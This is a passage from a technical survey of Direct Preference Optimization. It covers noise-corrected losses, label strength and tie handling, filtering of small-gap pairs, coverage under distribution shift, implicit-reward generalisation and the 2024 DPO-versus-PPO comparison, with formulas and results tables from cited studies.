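This is label smoothing, a standard technique in machine learning. It gives a single label a finite target, $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, and so limits the overfitting to unanimous labels that an earlier section described. But it doesn't undo the effect of mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that does:

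$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The minus sign removes what the flipped labels add on average. A label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m)-\varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m)$$

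because the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. On average, training on the flawed labels with this loss is the same as training on clean ones with DPO.

The next table compares the three losses when the true preference is 90% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

| | Best margin with many labels | Best margin with one fixed label | Weight at margin 0 | Weight at margin 3 |
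|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | Infinite | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.59 | 1.39 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 2.20 | Infinite | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Labelling mistakes shrink the margin, and conservative DPO shrinks it further. The corrected loss restores the true margin, but it makes the steps larger on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. When each pair has only one label, the corrected loss also has no lower bound, because $\ell(m)$ approaches zero as the margin grows while $-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$ keeps falling. The weight never drops below 0.33, so a model that can memorise its training pairs gains even more by doing so than it would under DPO.

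Chowdhury and colleagues also calculate that, when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the corrected loss needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO needs on clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. The calculation assumes a simplified class of policies and a reference model that covers the relevant answers well.

To test the correction, they trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 pairs to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels at random. A separate sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 after the flips. With the same flipped labels, the corrected loss scored 0.99 and conservative DPO scored 0.83. RLHF's score fell from 0.99 to 0.78, and applying the same correction to its reward model raised it to 0.94.

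These flips were exactly the kind of error the correction assumes. The flip rate is unknown in real data, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning $\varepsilon$. The correction worked less well for Cho and colleagues, who used pairs built from Reddit votes. Their LLaMA 7B model beat the starting model in 42% of comparisons after DPO, but in only 37% and 40% with the corrected loss at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 0.3. Conservative DPO scored 42% and 48% at the same settings. The missing lower limit may explain why the correction lowered the win rate, though Cho and colleagues didn't test that.

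### How much random error DPO can tolerate

Im and Li prove that enough data can overcome even a high rate of mistakes, in a simplified setting. Their prompts fall into two clusters, each with its own correct one-token answer, and training lasts a limited number of steps. A number $\gamma$ measures how tightly the model's internal vectors concentrate within each cluster, $d$ is the length of those vectors and $N$ is the number of labelled prompts. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and

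$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with high probability, the model ranks at most a share $c\,\exp\!\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$ of new pairs wrongly, where $c$ is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound, so mistakes below the threshold don't weaken the guarantee at all. The threshold approaches 50% as $N$ grows. When the clusters are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor that Chowdhury and colleagues found.

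Their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B used statements that do or don't express a given attitude, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. The model's internal vectors for the two kinds of statement were far apart when the attitude was a willingness to make acausal trades (a distance of 18.3), and closer when it was a desire to remove safety precautions (5.1). Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the first attitude than for the second, whether the loss was DPO, IPO or SLiC. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and stayed accurate with more flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both.

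A developer can measure this distance before training, which makes it a useful warning sign. But success was measured by how well the model ranked short, clear-cut statements. Written answers may be more sensitive to noise. *ROPO* cites a finding that a ten-point increase in noise can lower DPO's win rate by 30%.

### When the label measures something else

Suppose each labeller gives a summary 1.5 points for sounding definite and 1 point for being faithful. The unfaithful bridge summary then leads by half a point and wins 62% of comparisons. The labellers have made no mistakes, and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. With unlimited labels, DPO reaches a margin of 0.5 in favour of the unfaithful summary, which at a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of writing it by about 150. The noise correction would make this worse. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, it would raise the estimated preference from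 62% to 70% and widen the margin to 0.87.

Labels for general helpfulness can easily favour less accurate answers. An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is fluent, detailed and confident, but has to look something up to find out whether it's true. Annotators may therefore prefer an answer with an invented date to a correct statement that the source doesn't settle the question.

Mistakes also have the same effect as a wrong criterion when they are concentrated in certain pairs. If labellers can't follow technical answers and get 60% of those comparisons wrong, a true preference of 90% appears as 42% in the labels, and training DPO on more of them only reinforces the wrong order. If a tenth of the pairs are technical and the rest have no errors, the overall mistake rate is only 6%, which looks harmless.

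An experiment by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows that training on preference labels can lower a model's score on a task measure, although they designed it to answer another question. They started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model before its preference training and had a reward model rate several answers to each of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2. DPO on pairs of the best and worst answers raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges general answers, from 12.7% to 20.9%. The score on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, fell from 74.3 to 72.3. When each pair instead contained two of the poorer answers, the win rate was 15.2%, still above the starting model's, but the IFEval score fell to 66.5.

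Fine-tuning on the best answers alone also lowered the IFEval score, to 71.5. The answers that the reward model scored highest were therefore poor examples of following precise instructions, and the problem came more from the data than from DPO. The same procedure on prompts from UltraFeedback raised both scores, so general labels don't always conflict with a narrower goal.

For agents, a developer can sometimes check each label against a record of correct actions. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) builds pairs from the step at which two attempts at a customer-service task diverge. Its filter drops a pair if the rejected action was correct or if the preferred attempt had already gone wrong. It removed 57% of the candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline tasks, 14% in telecoms and 12% in banking. Some of the removed pairs may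 have had correct labels, since an earlier error doesn't make the later label false. The figures still suggest that labels can match the task much better in some domains than in others, even with the same labelling procedure.

Preference labels based on the wrong criterion need to be replaced. Researchers can ask labellers a narrower question, or build pairs in which the task determines the preferred response, as in the mathematics tutor and Context-DPO experiments. Using a language model as judge doesn't solve the problem by itself, since GPT-4 made mistakes when rating the tutor's feedback.

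### Using the strength of a preference

Several methods tell DPO how strong each preference is, which the plain label omits.

| Extra information | Loss for a pair | Best margin if the label never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, used as an offset $\Delta$ | $\ell(m-\Delta)$ | Infinite |
| Votes, used to estimate a share $\hat p$ | $\hat p\,\ell(m) + (1-\hat p)\,\ell(-m)$ | $\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$ |
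| Ties | $\ell(m-\alpha)$ for a win; for a tie, a loss that is lowest at 0 | Infinite for a win, 0 for a tie |
| Rating gap $g$, used as an offset | $\ell(m-\beta g/\beta_1)$ | Infinite |
| Rating gap $g$, used as a target | $\ell(m) + (g-m)^2/2V$ | Finite, somewhat above $g$ |

Amini and colleagues use an offset, which in their experiments is the logarithm of the difference $D$ between the two answers' scores. This gives a pair a starting weight of $D/(1+D)$, so a difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.09 and a difference of 6 gives 0.86. The offset mainly changes how much weight DPO gives each pair. It doesn't prevent overfitting, because the best margin on a fixed label is still infinite.

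In a toxicity experiment with 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset method cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as the offset method. The evidence on summaries is weaker. On 100 Reddit posts at each of five sampling temperatures, the offset method beat DPO between 48% and 62% of the time, and only the 62% result is clearly different from an even split.

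Cho and colleagues use votes. If the two answers have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, they estimate the preference as

$$\hat p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

where a larger $c$ demands more votes before the estimate moves away from 50%. With a $c$ of 1, votes of 101 to 9 give 91% and a target margin of 2.3, while votes of 15 to 14 give 52% and a target of 0.06. On the Reddit data, votes raised LLaMA 7B's win rate from 42% with DPO to 52%. Much of this may come from having a finite target at all, since plain IPO, which ignores votes, reached 49%. Adding votes to IPO is the cleaner test. It raised the length-controlled win rate on Reddit prompts by 3.6 points for Pythia 2.8B and 5.1 for LLaMA 7B, but by only 0.4 and 1.2 on general instructions.

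Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that allows a tie. In the version due to Rao and Kupper, the chance of a win is $\sigma(m-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ acts as a threshold below which a judge can't tell the answers apart. The chance of a tie is

$$(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

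which is highest when the margin is zero. They set $\alpha$ to 1.1, so that two equal answers tie half the time.

In a translation test, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence. The translations with the highest and lowest automatic scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, lowered performance at nearly every distance from the reference model. The tie-aware loss avoided this drop and matched DPO trained on only the clear pairs, while staying closer to the reference model. With this loss, the ties therefore limited drift but did not improve the best translations. A test on summaries gave a similar result.

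In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the gap between two ratings as either an offset or a target. In the formulas in the table, a smaller $\beta_1$ or $V$ means more trust in the ratings. They prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the number of labels required, intuitively because a large gap is hard to measure from choices alone. If one answer's true reward is 6 points higher, the worse answer wins about once in 400 comparisons, so labellers would need to make thousands of comparisons to establish the size of the gap. Accurate ratings give it directly. Averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the offset version had the highest win rates among the methods they compared, and the target version came second.

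Viano and colleagues also wanted to distinguish pairs of good answers from pairs of bad ones, but their losses can't do this because they use only the difference between the two ratings. Their losses treat a pair rated 9 and 8 the same as a pair rated 2 and 1.

### Whether to discard pairs with small differences

The simplest way to handle weak preferences is to discard them. The developers of Llama 3, quoted by Chen and colleagues, discarded pairs with similar responses. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small models to read text from documents, also drops pairs with similar scores, arguing that they cause conflicting updates.

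Suppose, as a rough model, that each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. If one answer is truly half a point better, the ratings will put the two in the wrong order 24% of the time. With a true gap of two points, that happens 0.2% of the time. Mistakes therefore cluster in pairs with small gaps, where it also matters least which answer is preferred. DPO still gives these pairs the same starting weight as the rest.

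Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that discarding pairs with small rating gaps is wasteful, since about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap of roughly a point or less. They agree that such pairs are bad for DPO. When they trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of 5,000 pairs, the set with the smallest gaps gave the lowest win rates. They propose setting aside the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, running DPO on the rest from the largest gap to the smallest, and then fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the pairs set aside.

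| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 4.8 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.9 |
| DPO, then fine-tuning on small-gap pairs | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.2 |

On Arena-Hard, Pang and colleagues' Llama model did worse than one trained with plain DPO, although they describe the improvement as consistent across the three benchmarks. The method is sensitive to the cut-off. When they raised it to 1.5, which sent half the pairs to fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate dropped to 3.8%, about where the model had started. The fairest comparison is with a run that stops after DPO on the large-gap pairs. Adding the fine-tuning stage to that run improved the length-controlled win rate but not the ordinary one, perhaps because it shortened answers that DPO had made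 too long.

A test from November 2026 suggests that the minimum rating gap used to filter pairs need not matter much. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies direct Nash optimisation, a relative of DPO that also trains on pairs. Raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the training set from 148,764 pairs to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. Nearly 99% of the pairs were therefore dispensable in that setting. The sweep doesn't show that the removed pairs were harmful, because it had no run without a filter, and a different run with a gap of two scored 43.9%, well above all five runs in the sweep.

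The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since neither recommends ordinary DPO on pairs whose answers are closest in quality. Fine-tuning on the preferred answer is reasonable when both answers are good, because a wrong label then does little damage, but it teaches the model to write poor answers when both are poor. A developer who has each answer's rating, and not just the preference label, can tell these cases apart.

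Two responses can also be close in wording but far apart in rating. For example, two solutions to a maths problem may differ by only one digit, with one right and the other wrong. A filter based on ratings would keep that pair, while a filter designed to prevent displacement might remove it.

### The preferred answer or the gap

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of what makes a preference pair useful. They ranked five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts by reward model score, then trained the same Tülu model on different pairings of those answers.

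| Preferred answer / rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (maths) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Fourth best / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Third best / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Second best / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best / second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 79.0 | 58.7 |

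A better preferred answer helped much more than a worse rejected one. But using the best answer instead of the fourth-best as the preferred one also widens the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so further datasets were built to separate the two effects. With the gap held nearly constant, better preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the AlpacaEval win rate. With identical preferred answers, a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Per point of reward score, better preferred answers added 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate and a wider gap added 0.3 to 0.9.

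Fine-tuning the model on the best answers, without any rejected ones, gave a score of 35.8 on AlpacaEval, close to the best DPO run's 36.5. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came from having good answers to imitate.

This seems to contradict the experiments by Geng and colleagues in an earlier section, where pairs of weak answers improved a stronger model and fine-tuning on the preferred ones made it worse. A simple model helps to reconcile them. Suppose quality is a single number, and that the preferred source, the rejected source and the reference model all produce answers with the same bell-shaped spread around averages of $\mu_+$, $\mu_-$ and $\mu_0$. Put these into the formula for the best policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p_+/p_-)^{1/\beta}$, with quality measured in standard deviations, and the trained model's average quality is

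$$\mu_0 + \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\beta}$$

Here, the preference data affect the optimum only through the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answers average 1, the preferred ones 2 and the reference model 3, then DPO with a β of 1 raises the model to 4, while perfect imitation of the preferred answers would lower it to 2. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than the preferred ones, but their formula for the optimum allows it.

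The formula extends the difference between the two sources beyond anything in the data. This is safe if the difference between a weak answer and a weaker one, such as fewer factual errors, also separates an excellent answer from a good one, but it fails if the difference is a quirk, like the extra heading in Geng and colleagues' experiment. Good preferred answers reduce this risk because they are examples of what the model should produce.

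The two sets of experiments also differed in how good the preferred answers were compared with the model's own. Fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers nearly tripled the AlpacaEval win rate, so those answers must have been much better than the model's own by that benchmark's standard. Geng and colleagues deliberately removed such answers, so the model could learn only from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. They tested knowledge, reasoning and other skills, and the choice of preferred answer also made less difference to such skills in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Using the best answer instead of the fourth-best as the preferred one raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, but raised MMLU by only 3.4 and GSM8K by only 1.1.

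Even the weakest pairs in the table doubled the AlpacaEval win rate. *DharmaOCR* generally drops pairs in which both answers score below 800 out of 1,000, because they give the model no clear target. That rule makes sense where better answers to the same prompts are available. When every available answer to a prompt is weak, though, it could discard pairs the model would have learned from.

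## Prompts and answers unlike the training pairs

Even with good labels, preference pairs don't cover every prompt a model will receive or every answer it might write. In a prompt shift, users bring topics or tasks that were missing from the training prompts, such as a court judgment given to the news summariser. In an answer shift, the prompts are familiar but the model starts to write answers unlike any in the pairs, such as summaries with invented quotations. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* and note that updating a model can itself cause an answer shift.

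A developer can prepare for a prompt shift by collecting more varied prompts before training. Preparing for an answer shift is harder, because DPO is meant to change the model's answers, and nobody knows in advance what the new ones will be. More labels on the stored answers don't help, because DPO, unlike RLHF, never samples answers from the current policy.

### Training on one kind of question and testing on another

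DPO can improve answers to prompts unlike those in the training pairs. The summarisers in earlier sections carried some skill from Reddit to news, and the search agent improved on six benchmarks written by other people. But a test by Gopalan and colleagues shows that results can depend heavily on how closely the pairs match the task. They turned MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each, into preference pairs, with the correct option preferred and a wrong one rejected. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same model on UltraFeedback, the general instruction set described earlier, and tested it on MMLU-Pro. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, with subjects ordered by its score before training.

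| | Before | DPO, pairs from MMLU-Pro | DPO, general pairs | AuxDPO, general pairs | IPO, general pairs | DPO-Positive, general pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 25.4 | 46.6 | 27.1 | 39.3 | 31.7 | 32.6 |
| Biology | 55.9 | 76.5 | 52.4 | 75.1 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| Health | 41.8 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
| Economics | 39.0 | 59.2 | 37.8 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| History | 38.1 | 55.0 | 32.6 | 47.4 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
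| Law | 27.3 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 34.5 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| Computer science | 24.4 | 42.8 | 26.6 | 38.9 | 31.5 | 31.2 |
| Business | 13.2 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Maths | 11.8 | 29.0 | 16.5 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 |
| Chemistry | 10.4 | 37.1 | 16.3 | 26.8 | 21.6 | 21.7 |
| Engineering | 10.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 | 32.2 | 26.0 | 28.5 |

DPO added 21 points when trained on pairs from the benchmark, but less than two when trained on general pairs. With the general pairs, scores in biology, history and law fell by three to six points. Scores in economics and health also fell, but those drops were small enough that they could be due to chance.

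Scores fell in the five subjects where the model had started best. In chemistry and engineering, it had started near random guessing, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. General training may have improved the form of its answers in every subject while damaging some of the knowledge behind them, though Gopalan and colleagues don't test this explanation. Part of the 21-point gain may likewise come from learning how to take this kind of test, which makes the gain less impressive. The comparison also mixes the two kinds of shift, since UltraFeedback differs from MMLU-Pro in both its questions and the form of its answers.

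The other losses transferred better than DPO. AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to help fit the labels, reached 52.0% with pairs from the benchmark and kept about half of that gain with general pairs. DPO-Positive kept 32% of its gain, IPO 29% and DPO only 8%. IPO and DPO were almost level with pairs from the benchmark, at 47.2% and 46.6%, so they differed mainly with general pairs. A finite target that limits how far training moves the model could explain this difference, but so could a better choice of β. Careful tuning removed most of the difference between DPO and IPO in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

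AuxDPO nearly always beat the other methods on the three models Gopalan and colleagues trained. They conclude that it did so on all three, but on Llama 3.2 1B, IPO on general pairs did slightly more than AuxDPO to improve how often the model ranked the correct option above a wrong one. The theory behind AuxDPO concerns policies too limited to express the reward, so it doesn't explain why AuxDPO transfers better to new subjects. Perhaps the auxiliary variables absorb quirks of the training pairs that the policy would otherwise learn.

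### How well the data covers what the policy may write

Coverage is the usual way to analyse an answer shift mathematically. It asks how much more often a policy might write an answer than the process that produced the training answers did. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the training answers come from the reference model, and require that

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

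Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. Global coverage means that the preference data covers the responses of every policy that training could produce. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Their counterexample for DPO has three answers, one of which the reference model never writes. In the bridge example, suppose the reference model writes only the cautious and confident summaries, never the false one about a demolished bridge, and that DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are nearly right. Each is too low by 0.1, so the margin between them is exactly right. But at a β of 0.1, an implicit reward that is 0.1 too low multiplies a summary's probability by $e^{-1}$, so each of the two gets only 37% of the probability it should have. The remaining 63% goes to the false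 summary, and the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the false summary because the policy generates it. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the best policy can't exceed $2R/\beta$. Song and colleagues bound how far DPO and RLHF each fall short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective. The shortfall is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the reward on the reference model's answers. $C$ is the global constant for DPO and the local constant for RLHF, and the local constant is never larger than the global one.

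A real language model gives every answer some probability, so global coverage technically holds, but the constant $C$ is enormous. If the reference model gives the cautious summary a log-probability of −40, a policy that always wrote it would need a $C$ of about $2 \times 10^{17}$, which would make the guarantee worthless. The guarantee for RLHF can be nearly as weak. With scores between −5 and 5 and a β of 0.1, the KL limit is 100. Even a KL divergence of 0.9 lets a policy write, 10% of the time, an answer that the reference model writes once in 220,000 tries. The theorem explains why fresh answers help, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

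Gopalan and colleagues reply that coverage alone is not enough for DPO. In their three-answer example, the reference model writes each answer a third of the time, so $C$ is 3, yet DPO can make the policy worse than it was before training. This is consistent with the result from Song and colleagues, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the training data. The policy in the example is too limited to meet that assumption. DPO therefore needs both good coverage and a policy that can express the reward. Gopalan and colleagues also doubt whether training would produce the bad policy in the counterexample, but the experiments on falling probabilities in an earlier section suggest that something similar does happen, though less completely.

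A shift in probability towards answers outside the training pairs can also be an improvement. Song and colleagues describe a policy that assigns probabilities to answers according to their features, and whose training data doesn't contain the best answer. For example, suppose three summaries contain zero, one and two caveats, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the policy can only learn how much to favour caveats. The data compares only the first two summaries. At a β of 1, DPO learns from them that each caveat adds one point of reward, and the probabilities move from a third each to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both summaries in the data lose probability to the best one, which no labeller saw. If a second caveat had made the summary unreadable, the same training would have done harm.

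### Holding the policy back where the data is thin

Song and colleagues used their analysis to design hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on new answers from the policy. These answers don't need labels, so HyPO needs no reward model, but the developer has to generate text throughout training.

On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO had a higher win rate in comparable experiments. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general instructions. DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. Both methods raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

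Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid generating answers during training. They start from a weaker notion of coverage that concerns only the policy one hopes to match:

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the training answers. If the best policy always gives an answer that makes up a tenth of the data, $C^*$ is 10, however badly the data covers the other answers. The guarantees for DPO depend instead on the largest value of this sum over all policies. If some answer makes up only a millionth of the data, that value is at least a million.

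Earlier methods with guarantees based on $C^*$ needed to know $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, or a model close to it. With UltraFeedback, a developer can't know it, because many of the answers come from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, gets round this with an ensemble:

1. Split the preference pairs into a few equal parts.
2. Train a separate low-rank adapter on each part with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss.
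3. When answering a prompt, give each possible answer the lowest probability that any of the adapted models gives it, then rescale.

Suppose one model gives the cautious, confident and false summaries probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. Taking the lower probability for each summary gives 50%, 10% and 5%, which rescale to 77%, 15% and 8%. The first model had drifted towards the false summary by accident, and the second cancels most of that drift because it learned from different pairs. The full method also corrects for differences in the models' overall reward levels.

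In tests on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply for every model Barla and colleagues tried. Stopping DPO where the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not select its best checkpoint. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. At its best epoch, PEPO won 76% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87% with Mistral 7B. χ²PO, the better of the two earlier methods, won 71% and 83%.

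PEPO's proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and its bound grows with the square of the number of possible answers, so it supports the principle but gives no usable bound for language. Two or three models worked best, since each extra model leaves less data for the others. PEPO also has to run all the models to answer a prompt and never produces a single set of weights, so it can't be used as an intermediate step before further training.

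### Whether implicit rewards generalise worse

Even when trained on the same data, DPO may learn something different from a separate reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says that DPO trades generalisation for simplicity. Two studies have tested this by comparing how well DPO's implicit reward and a separate reward model rank new pairs.

Lin and colleagues trained three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one dataset at a time and tested them on five others. On new pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the separate reward model were about equally accurate. On the other datasets, the separate reward model was the more accurate of the two in over 90% of comparisons, although the implicit reward was only 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. Tests with only new prompts (news articles in place of Reddit posts) and with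 only new answers (from Llama 3 8B) gave the same result.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated pattern in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, where they trained both kinds of reward on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
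|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | New pairs, same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General instructions | Same dataset, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General instructions | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New pairs, same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Another maths dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | General instructions and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and ten points better when the subject changed from general instructions to maths and code. Lin and colleagues may have found only the disadvantage because they tested on chat, instructions and summaries.

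Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the words themselves. A language model holds an internal vector $h$ for the text so far and an output vector $u$ for each token, and for one-token answers

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = (u_w - u_l)\cdot h$$

If DPO changes only the output vectors, training on a pair in which "Yes" is preferred to "No" changes only the vectors of those two tokens, so the model learns nothing about "Sure" or "Never". A separate reward model scores every answer with the same vector $v$, as $v \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the model's internal vector for the whole text. An update to $v$ therefore carries over to other answers with similar meanings if the model represents them similarly.

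Real training changes the internal vectors too, but the weakness remains. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original phrases perfectly. On reworded versions, the reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so training had reversed the implicit reward's ranking of the reworded phrases.

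They also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must be able to write good answers, not just recognise them. They trained Pythia 1B on pairs of routes through a network, where the preferred route visited every point once and returned to the start. The implicit reward ranked the right route higher 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the separate reward model, yet the model couldn't write a single correct route itself. This is possible because the margin depends on how much the answers' probabilities change relative to their starting values, not on how high they end up. If a correct answer starts with a probability of one in a trillion, raising it 22,000-fold could produce a margin of 1 at a β of 0.1 and still leave the probability at one in 45 million.

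This is some of the most direct evidence that DPO can overfit to the wording of its training pairs, though a model that ranks paraphrases badly may still generate good answers.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* adds a statistical reason to expect DPO to need more data. Suppose answers have $d$ measurable features, only $k$ of them affect the reward, and there are $n$ labels. A reward model trained to find a small set of relevant features can reach an error of about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error in the same constructed task is at least of order $d/n$. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the first figure is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. This advantage requires a reward that depends on few features and a training method that exploits this, which ordinary reward modelling may not do.

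### The 2024 comparison with PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early comparison of the two methods. On Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model's answers won 42% of the time and the DPO model's won 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was larger on a safety dataset. A Llama 2 7B model trained on general instructions gave safe answers 42% of the time. DPO raised this to 55% and PPO to 99.5%.

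The main cause seems to have been the mismatch between the model and the stored answers. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset before DPO, it reached 72%. When they had the model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model and repeated this for four rounds, DPO reached 99.9%. But its answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

The results on programming contests were the most damaging to DPO. Running each program against test cases shows whether it is correct. The next table gives the results for Code Llama 34B. The first three columns show the share of APPS benchmark problems solved in five attempts. The last shows the share of CodeContests problems solved when the model writes 1,000 programs for each problem and submits ten.

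| | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on stored programs | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Repeated DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After DPO on stored programs, the model wrote meaningless fragments. The training pairs came from the dataset rather than from the model, and this is the case where a mismatch between the training answers and the model's own does the most damage. A run that ends at exactly zero has also probably collapsed in a way that other settings could have avoided.

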